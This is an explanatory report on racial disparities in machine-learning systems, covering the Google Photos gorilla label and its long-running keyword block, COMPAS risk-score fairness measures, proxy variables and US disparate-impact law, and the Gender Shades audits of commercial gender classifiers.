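# Racial disparities in machine-learning systems: photo labels, face recognition, criminal-risk scores and delivery maps

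## Terms, measures and the first reports

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. The term applies to hiring filters, credit scores, face recognition and many other automated systems, and the difference may or may not be unfair. Statisticians use "bias" in an older, narrower sense to mean a consistent error in one direction, such as when a delivery forecast is always two hours too early.

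Three reports from 2015 and 2016 became the standard early examples of racial bias in machine-learning systems. In June 2015 the web developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* and WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) covered the episode. In April 2016 Bloomberg reported that Amazon's same-day delivery left out many mostly Black neighbourhoods in large US cities, as Brueck recounted in *Is Amazon Prime Too White?* (2016). A month later ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

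Critics soon treated these cases as one problem. Within weeks of the ProPublica report, Crawford (2016) discussed the photo label and the risk score together in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. The neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein's Nautilus essay, *Are Algorithms Building the New Infrastructure of Racism?* (2017), did the same with the risk score and the delivery map. But a photo label, a forecast about a defendant and a delivery boundary are quite different products, so comparing them requires a shared vocabulary.

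### From examples to a decision

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. People can easily recognise a cat but cannot write down the rules they use, so developers collect many pictures that someone has marked "cat" or "not cat" and let a program adjust itself until its outputs match the marks. The result is a model, which is useful because it can generalise to pictures outside the collection. It does this well only if the examples were numerous, varied and correctly marked. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, adds that examples about people nearly always reflect the prejudices and inequalities of the time and place they come from.

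A label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. For a photograph it might be "dog"; for a defendant it might be "arrested again within two years". Often the label is only the closest available record of what the developers care about. No one has a list of everyone who committed a crime, so the makers of risk scores use arrests, which also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. Failure to appear in court is a much more reliable label, because courts record who turned up. A flaw in the label does more damage than a flaw in most other variables, because the model is trained to predict the label and reproduces its flaws.

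For a yes-or-no question, a system usually outputs a score. In the ideal case described in *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, the score is the share of people with the same recorded characteristics who had the outcome. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone whose score lies above it. If a false alarm and a missed case are equally harmful, a threshold of one half minimizes the total harm. Otherwise, the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms, so a court that considered a needless detention nine times as bad as a missed reoffender would flag only people with a risk above 90%. That ratio is a judgement about harm that the training data cannot supply.

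Moving the threshold can also change the size of a racial gap. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* first counted medium and high scores as flags and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. When only high scores counted, they were three times as likely.

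Not every system in this report is known to use machine learning. Google Photos does, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, does not publish how it calculates its scores from 137 questions. The textbook uses Amazon's delivery map as its first example of a demographic disparity, though its authors say they do not know how much machine learning contributed to it.

### The outcome table

Most arguments about risk scores depend on a few fractions. Suppose a score is meant to predict rearrest within two years, and a court applies it to 100 people in each of two groups. These numbers are invented.

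| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, later rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 30 | 72 |
| Base rate | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

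The base rate is the share of a group recorded as having the outcome, such as rearrest. The false positive rate is the share of people the system flagged among those who were not rearrested. The false negative rate is the share of people the system did not flag among those who were rearrested. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were later rearrested.

"Positive" here means that the predicted outcome occurs, whether or not that outcome is desirable. This causes a lot of confusion. A false positive hurts a defendant, but in hiring, if the prediction is "will be a good employee", a false negative hurts the applicant.

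A flag is equally predictive in both groups, with six in ten flagged people later rearrested. Yet among people who are never rearrested, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. Neither fact can be inferred from the system's overall accuracy of 72% across all 200 people. When base rates differ, this kind of conflict is very hard to avoid, for reasons proved later in this report.

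Calibration is related to positive predictive value but is stricter. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. Among people who score 7, for example, the same share are rearrested in Group A as in Group B. This guarantees nothing about any one person who scores 7. The flag in the table has equal positive predictive values but is not calibrated, because 40% of unflagged people in Group A are rearrested (20 of 50), compared with 10% in Group B (8 of 80). A finer score that produces the same flags could still be calibrated if many of the unflagged people in Group A scored just below the threshold.

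Ordinary training tends to produce calibration without anyone trying for it, if the inputs reveal group membership. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained on US census data to predict income produced scores that were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian respondents. So a vendor who shows that a score is calibrated has established a real property of the score, but has not necessarily shown that anyone worked to make it fair.

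### Why deleting race is not enough

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. Arrest is a proxy for crime, and in much of the United States a ZIP code is a proxy for race. *Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) traces the link between address and race to practices such as redlining, the systematic refusal of mortgages and insurance to residents of particular neighbourhoods because of their race. Congress outlawed redlining in 1968, but the residential pattern persisted.

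A model can still treat races differently after race is removed from its inputs. In a small example, a lender has 100 Black and 100 white borrowers in two ZIP codes, North and South. Eighty of the Black borrowers and 20 of the white borrowers live in North, and the rest live in South. In the lender's records, 40% of Black borrowers and 20% of white borrowers have missed payments, and within each race the rate is the same in both ZIP codes.

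Now the lender deletes race and trains a model on ZIP code alone. In North, 36 of the 100 borrowers missed payments (32 Black, 4 white). In South, 24 did (8 Black, 16 white). The model assigns a risk of 36% to everyone in North and 24% to everyone in South. With a threshold of 30%, the lender turns down 80% of Black borrowers and 20% of white ones. ZIP code did not itself affect repayment, and it was useful to the model only because it carried information about race.

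Deleting race did soften the result, since a model with race as an input would, at the same threshold, have turned down every Black borrower and no white one. This effect fades as inputs are added. *Classification* uses the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website is almost no evidence of whether a person is a woman, but many such visits together can identify gender quite accurately. Deleting the sensitive attribute therefore leaves a model trained on such signals essentially unchanged. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* use a simulated ZIP-code model to test the hope that a model without race cannot discriminate by race, which they call a "folk theory".

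The lender could sometimes delete the proxies too, but they often carry information that bears on the decision. The COMPAS questionnaire does not include race, and Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because removing them lowers accuracy. Saxena and colleagues make a similar point about mortgages, where a ZIP code may reflect local crime rates that a lender has a legitimate reason to consider. Deleting data can also make discrimination harder to detect. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that cannot check its job-applicant ranking system for discrimination by religion or politics because it never collected that information.

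### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Under US law, what happened at this lender might be disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and it usually involves intent. Disparate impact means applying a rule that does not mention race but burdens one racial group more, without adequate justification. SHRM's *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, a guide for personnel managers, illustrates the difference with hiring tests. An employer who tests a skill only in certain minority applicants commits disparate treatment, while one who tests everybody but unintentionally screens out minority applicants at a higher rate has a disparate impact problem. A lender who used race as an input would be committing disparate treatment. Using ZIP code would normally raise a question of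 disparate impact, unless the lender chose it as a cover for race.

A disparate impact claim requires more than a statistical gap. In employment cases, as Knappenberger explained in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the worker first had to show a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that caused it. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The four-fifths rule, a common screen for the first step, flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. If the court in the outcome table released everyone without a flag, it would release 50% of Group A and 80% of Group B, a ratio of 62.5%, which is below the 80% threshold.

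*When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US advocacy coalition, argues that disparate treatment law misses most of the harm from automated systems, because few developers set out to discriminate and outsiders can seldom inspect the data or the model to find out. A claim based on outcomes needs no proof of intent, but it does need a statute that covers the activity. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the textbook, shows that the main federal statutes cover specific sectors, namely employment, housing, credit and federally funded programmes.

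Federal agencies spent much of 2026 retreating from the outcome-based doctrine. They cannot repeal a statute, but they decide what the federal government will enforce. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment commission's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The same week, the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding part of its own civil rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to assess* (2026). The employment commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC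 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Where a disparity can enter

The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* warns that bias can enter a machine-learning project at any step. Five places matter for the cases that follow.

1. Who is in the data. A model usually does worse on a group with few examples, and an average can hide it: if a group makes up a tenth of the test cases and the system fails on half of them while getting everyone else right, the overall error is only 5%.
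2. What the data record. Camera makers long tuned colour balance to lighter skin, so a photograph of a dark face could lose detail before any model processed it.
3. Which label the developers choose. A model of the "good employee" trained on managers' ratings inherits the managers' prejudices, and one trained on sales figures may inherit the customers'.
4. Where the threshold sits. The same scores can yield a wider or narrower gap depending on the cut-off.
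5. How people use the output. Police who patrol a flagged district more heavily make more arrests there, and those arrests can go into the next round of training data. When the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on Oakland records, it would have targeted Black people for drug crimes at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs about equally.

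Several of these causes can operate at once, and one cannot tell from the size of a disparity which of them produced it. Interpretability and auditing are two proposed ways to find out.

Interpretability means letting people see what a model's output depends on, either by using a simple model or by examining a complex one. At the imaginary lender, it would show that every decision depended on the ZIP code, but not that the ZIP code was a proxy for race.

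An audit is a structured test of a system's behaviour or records against a stated standard, done by its maker or by outsiders. Bloomberg's reporters did something close to an audit when they copied the list of served ZIP codes from the source code of Amazon's web page and compared it with census figures on race. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes the procedure.

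## Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google launched Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It automatically sorted users' pictures into albums by what they showed. On June 28, Jacky Alciné, then 22, was scrolling through his albums and saw that the app had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had filed a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert under "Gorillas". Alciné told WNYC that of all the derogatory terms the app could have used, it had used one that goes back to slavery.

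Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked what sample images could have led to the label. About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network, asked for permission to examine the data in his account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. After the first fix, Alciné reported that a search for "gorilla" still brought up two photos. Zunger replied that the app should no longer make albums with that label, but that searches could still bring up photos in which the software had not detected a face. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces the exchange.

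Google removed the label from the app after a couple of failed adjustments, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. WNYC reported that the whole repair took 14 hours, though Google was still working on fixes on July 1. The company said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Zunger promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces and on handling words that need care when labelling photos of people, since those words vary by language.

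### How a photo app chooses its labels

An image labeller scores each picture against every word on a fixed list, usually from 0 to 1, and the app shows the words above a cut-off. *What Google sees in an image*, an analysis by the search consultancy RESONEO, gives an example from Google's image search in which a picture of hiking boots in snow scores 0.99 for "footwear", 0.98 for "snow" and 0.95 for "tree".

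Standard training penalizes all wrong labels equally, so calling a dog a horse counts as much as calling a person a gorilla, even though the second mistake is an insult. Google Photos also made many harmless mistakes in 2015. Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) quotes a reporter who found that it labeled clocks as hubcaps and a friend's bloody elbow as "food". Colorlines' *ICYMI* records Zunger's tweet that until recently it had confused white faces with dogs and seals. Those errors are embarrassing too, but they do not repeat a slur. The software will treat the two kinds of error differently only if a person builds in that distinction.

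Developers can do this by changing the cut-off. In this example, which uses invented scores, they first set it at 0.60 for every word and then raise it to 0.95 for "gorilla" alone.

| Photo | Score for "gorilla" | Cut-off 0.60 | Cut-off 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends at a dim concert | 0.64 | Labelled "gorilla" | Not labelled |
| Gorilla in daylight | 0.98 | Labelled "gorilla" | Labelled "gorilla" |
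| Gorilla behind dirty glass | 0.71 | Labelled "gorilla" | Not labelled |
| Underexposed photo of a friend | 0.96 | Labelled "gorilla" | Labelled "gorilla" |

The stricter cut-off prevents one of the two insulting labels but also misses one real gorilla. Under the earlier rule for choosing cut-offs, 0.95 is right if a false label is 19 times as bad as a missed one, and 0.999 is right if it is 999 times as bad. Blocking the word has the same effect as setting a cut-off that no score can reach. The rule also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that only one in a thousand photos scoring 0.999 shows something other than a gorilla. To check that for dark-skinned people, a company would need many thousands of test photos of them.

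Google later restricted a different label, "gun". In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, showed that Google Vision, an image-labelling service, applied "gun" to an image of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. With a light overlay on the skin, the label changed to "tool". Google apologised and now shows "gun" only when certainty is high, according to Kayser-Bril in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

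Zunger's tweets hint at another safeguard that suppresses certain words whenever the software detects a face. That would explain why the remaining search results were photos in which the software had detected no face. If face detection fails more often on dark skin, this safeguard would also fail more often for the people it is supposed to protect.

### Why the error happened

Google published no full account of the cause, and some explanations have much better evidence than others. The best-supported explanation is a lack of Black people in the training data. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said the company had not put enough photos of Black people in the collection. They gave no figures, and the newspaper did not name them. But a Google spokesman,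 Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that the company had since improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets", and many face collections of the period contained mostly light-skinned faces. A shortage of dark-skinned faces would explain why the model recognised them poorly, but not why it chose the label "gorilla" rather than, for example, "seal". Gorillas' dark fur is a plausible reason for that choice, though this is a guess.

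Lighting is a weaker explanation. Zunger mentioned problems with skin tones and lighting in face recognition. Alciné noticed that the app made the mistake only in photos of him with this one friend, and those came from a concert. So his skin colour alone did not trigger it. Stage lighting may have contributed, but so could the pose, the camera angle or the friend's own appearance, and a handful of photos from one evening is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

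The label list made the error possible, since an app cannot apply the label "gorilla" if its list doesn't include it. A later experiment on another model suggests that a different list might also have steered Google's model towards a correct label.

The former employees said Google missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. They did not say that no Black employees had tried it. Better testing would not have stopped the model from learning the confusion, but it might have kept users from seeing the result. Years later, Google found in internal tests that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed the problem before customers had access, a person who worked there at the time told The New York Times.

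Kayser-Bril also raises the possibility that the people who tagged the training pictures deliberately used racist terms, but gives no evidence that this happened at Google. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

### The block, from 2015 to 2026

The removal of the label lasted, though it had looked like an emergency measure. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes three tests. In the first, the magazine searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. The app easily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It returned results for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan", and also for "capuchin" and "colobus" as long as the search didn't include the word "monkey".

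For the second test, WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two animal charities. Some appeared under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", but the rest were hard to find by any search. The third test used more than 10,000 pictures from face-recognition research to see how the app handled words for people. Searching for "African american" returned a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of women of various races. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had censored "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

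The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 on four companies' photo services, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Since "baboon" and "orangutan" had worked five years earlier, Google seems to have widened the block. Apple Photos had the same gap, although a search for "gorilla" found a photo of a roll of Gorilla Tape because the app could read the text. Both apps recognised lemurs, which look much less like people. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals. Amazon Photos returned gorillas along with other primates.

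Forty-four pictures are enough to reveal a blocked word but far too few to measure how often a model confuses people with apes, which neither test tried to do. When shown a gorilla, Google Lens, which identifies objects in photos, did not name the animal but offered similar pictures of gorillas, which suggests that Google's technology could recognize them by then. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. Apple declined to comment. Its problem dated back to at least 2019, when the personal blog post *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* described a search for "gorilla" that returned nothing from a library containing photos of gorillas.

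Google Photos has since added Ask Photos, a search feature built on Google's Gemini models that can handle questions such as what someone ate on a trip to Barcelona. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information &amp; assistance* still calls it experimental. In July 2026, Google added a quick switch between Ask Photos and the older search (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*).

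It is unconfirmed whether "gorilla" still returns nothing in either mode, but some other words apparently do. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's complaint that "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" fail in both modes, while "hemp" brings up the same photos. Android Authority blames Gemini's safety filters but acknowledges that they would not explain the failure in classic search. A list of blocked words, like the one Google confirmed in 2018, would explain the failure in both modes.

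### The same mistake in other models

The underlying confusion may persist after one word is blocked, so the evidence has to come from systems that outsiders can test. AlgorithmWatch examined one after a Berlin lawyer reported that his iPhone 8 had put some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril reported that Apple's software labelled two versions of a cartoon image "People", but added "Animal" only to the version with darker-skinned characters. Google Vision labelled the darker version "Mammals". When the journalists put a dark overlay on other cartoon characters, Google's service switched from a human label to an animal one in most cases.

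An overlay changes the skin and very little else, so this test comes closer to isolating skin colour than the Alciné photos do. But it used only a few drawings and yielded no error rate. Apple's labelling was also erratic in general, and had tagged a white colleague's children as "Animal" too. A Google director called the result "unacceptable", and Apple did not reply.

OpenAI provided an actual rate in 2021 for CLIP, a model it had trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP converts a picture and any phrase into comparable strings of numbers, then picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Users can therefore write their own label list. In the test, which first appeared in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the model had to sort 10,000 face photos from a collection called FairFace. The list contained 14 labels for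 race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, gave these results:

| Group in FairFace | Non-human labels | Crime-related labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
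| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces received animal labels nearly twice as often as those of any other group, while white faces received the most crime labels. The 14.4% figure can't be taken as the rate a photo app would have produced, because CLIP had to choose a label for every face, with no cut-off for withholding one. The results also depended heavily on the list of labels. Young people received many of the bad labels, and when the researchers added "child" to the list, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, with the same photos and model.

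Three years later, Meta researchers found a wider gap with a different set-up. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested several models on videos of more than 5,500 paid or volunteer participants who had given their own age and gender. The models chose from a standard list of 1,000 labels, mostly objects and animals, plus "people" and "face". A result counted as harmful if most of a model's top five guesses were primates, "pig" or "cockroach". On average, the models produced harmful results for 72.9% of the darkest-skinned people and 21.6% of lighter-skinned people. Only two labels were plainly human, so even a good model had to fill three of its five places with something else. This inflates the absolute rates, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the difference between groups.

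In that study, every video of 245 people drew harmful labels, so bad lighting in a single shot is unlikely to explain them. BLIP-2, a newer model that beat CLIP on standard benchmarks, had a larger relative gap, at 44.5% against CLIP's 6.7%. But BLIP-2 gave its harmful labels much lower confidence scores than CLIP did, so a sensible cut-off would have removed more of them.

If missing data caused the original error, more data ought to reduce it. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested this on 14 open versions of CLIP, some trained on 400 million captioned web images and others on 2 billion. The researchers gave each model studio portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, with "human being" and OpenAI's seven offensive labels as the options. Models trained on the larger set were less likely to choose an ape label. With the larger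 set, the probability of "criminal" fell in the smaller models, by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men, but rose in the larger models, by 65% and 69%.

The evidence for the result on large models is limited because it comes from a single model design, and only one version of that design was trained on the 2 billion images. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that a different choice of labels could reverse the findings. Still, the result has a plausible explanation. Earlier work summarised in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that the larger web collection contained a greater share of hateful material, so scaling up added both more faces and more slurs.

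However, *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reported that among models trained on random internet pictures without captions or labels, larger ones chose human labels for faces more often, across genders and skin tones. The absence of captions may explain why the larger models did better.

All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier. The models of 2026 are far better at recognising what a picture shows, so the rates above do not apply to them. It is unconfirmed how often Gemini would mistake a person for an animal in Google Photos, and BLIP-2's results are a reason not to assume that a stronger model has a smaller racial gap.

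### Whether blocking was right

Marconi defended Google's block by saying that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", because people rarely need it and the mistake reinforces a vicious stereotype. The argument is stronger because Google Photos has so many users, 500 million in 2018. If each had 1,000 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still have produced 500 offensive labels. No developer can test for errors that rare, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC in 2015 that companies using this technology would have to deal with the fact that there will be mistakes.

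Users lose little from the block, though it grew from one word in 2015 to apparently every monkey and ape by 2023. A more serious objection is that blocking a word doesn't correct the model's confusion. The model can still group a Black person with animals under another label, as Google Vision did with "Mammals". The block also hides any progress. The New York Times pointed out that Google worked on the technology behind the scenes but never let users judge the results. When told in 2023 that the word was still missing, Alciné said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

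Blocking the word was clearly the right decision in the first days, since it worked at once and had almost no drawbacks. By Mitchell's reasoning, keeping it blocked for years is defensible too. Google's silence is harder to defend, because the company could have kept the word blocked and still published how often its labeller mistakes people for animals, broken down by skin tone. OpenAI published a similar table for CLIP.

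## The Gender Shades tests of commercial face analysis

Google published no error rates by skin tone for its photo labels, so outsiders had little evidence beyond screenshots. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, measured such rates for services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so her own employer's service was among those tested. Buolamwini got the idea while building an art installation, when she noticed that the commercial program tracking users' heads seemed to be biased, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*.

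Researchers call this task gender classification. It uses a single picture, whereas face recognition compares two pictures to judge whether they show the same person. All three services answered either male or female, which made them easy to score, and random guessing would be right half the time. The Gender Shades researchers used these two categories because the products did. The categories leave out many people, and *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that such services do even worse on them.

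### The portraits and the results

The test set was official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and the skin colours of people in the African and Nordic countries are typically near opposite ends of the human range. Official portraits are an easy test because the subjects pose in fairly steady light. Errors would probably be more common on ordinary snapshots.

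The researchers classified skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, so it is coarse for everyone else. A dermatologist assigned the final type to each portrait. Because a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one, the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They preferred skin type to race because people who count as Black in the United States have many different skin colours and racial categories vary between countries.

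In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services. This table gives the percentage of each group that each service got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
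| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Face++ was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Its overall accuracy would have been higher on the usual test sets. For example, IJB-A, a face collection released by the US government, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. Face++ would have scored about 96.7% on IJB-A if its error rate for each group had stayed the same.

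Splitting the results by skin type or gender alone also misleads. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but its error rate was 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. It was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Checking only skin type would have suggested a problem with dark skin in general, while checking only gender would have hidden the much lower error rate for lighter-skinned women. Grouping skin types into "darker" and "lighter" hides some variation too. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to a House committee, reports error rates of up to 47% for women with the skin types associated with Blackness, barely better than guessing.

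### The explanation the researchers gave

Photo quality could have explained the disparities, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the count for South Africa alone, where the portraits had comparable resolution and the most consistent lighting. The members there included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few to show that their true error rate was zero, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

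The researchers suspected that the training data caused the gap. None of the companies disclosed theirs, so the evidence came indirectly from public collections of faces. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for testing gender and age classifiers. Buolamwini later listed seven prominent collections in which their share ranged from 64.4% to 94.6%. Skewed test sets explain how a company could overlook the gap, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it, since a company might train on different pictures.

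Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, so they did not attribute the errors to skin colour alone.

### The 2019 re-test

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, before publication, and all three released new versions within months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports the results of a second test on the same portraits in August 2018. This test added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon (whose product is Rekognition) and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

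| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All five services misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The three publicly named companies improved their results for darker-skinned women, and their total error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Public naming seems to have pushed these companies to act, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their progress is unknown.

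The errors fell quickly on the same portraits, which is evidence against photo quality as the cause. Microsoft and IBM credited better training data, which fits the researchers' explanation, but the companies did not publish enough to rule out other changes.

The services may also have improved only on this particular test, since the first paper contained enough information for anyone to rebuild it. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, found that Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women on the portraits had dropped to 3.3%, and warned that companies might in effect have trained on them. Their main tests used a large collection of mugshots, because they also wanted to study face recognition, which the portraits did not allow. On the mugshots, Amazon misclassified 7.1% of pictures of African-American women and 0.5% of pictures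 of white men, while Microsoft misclassified 3.7% and 0.2%. These gaps are much smaller in percentage points than those of 2017, but African-American women were still more than ten times as likely as white men to be misclassified.

Qiu and colleagues also trained their own classifier on about 466,000 pictures from eight public collections. It misclassified 19.6% of the darker-skinned women in the parliament portraits, close to Microsoft's rate in 2017. Ordinary training on publicly available faces was apparently enough to produce the gap.

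### Amazon's objections

Amazon called the re-test misleading. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, objected that the researchers had used gender classification to judge face recognition, which relies on different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the press coverage and added that the study gave no evidence that police made any substantial use of gender classification.

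Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for recognising faces. Qiu and colleagues found that a face-recognition program was less likely to confuse two people when software had misjudged the gender of one of them. But people whose gender the software guessed correctly in some pictures and wrongly in others were more likely to go unrecognised in another photo of themselves. According to DevClass, supporters of the study replied in an open letter that the researchers had never claimed to measure recognition accuracy. The researchers had, however, invited the confusion by writing that their paper would expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". Face recognition also has racial gaps, which the next section covers.

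Wood's second objection concerned confidence scores. Rekognition attaches a score to each answer, and Amazon recommends ignoring answers below 99% when a mistake could hurt someone. The re-test accepted every answer, whatever its score. This threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because it counted only answers above 99% confidence.

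A strict cut-off can also hide errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a service gets 17 of 100 women wrong, and a cut-off then discards 45 of its answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. Two errors remain among 55 answers, a rate of 3.6%, but 45 women get no answer. In 2017, IBM's scores were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people but fell as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a cut-off would probably have discarded more answers about them. A fair comparison has to report how many answers the cut-off discards for each group.

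Buolamwini replied that software can give wrong results with high confidence and that customers often keep the default settings, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The Washington County sheriff's office, which used Rekognition to find leads, told Gizmodo that it set no confidence threshold.

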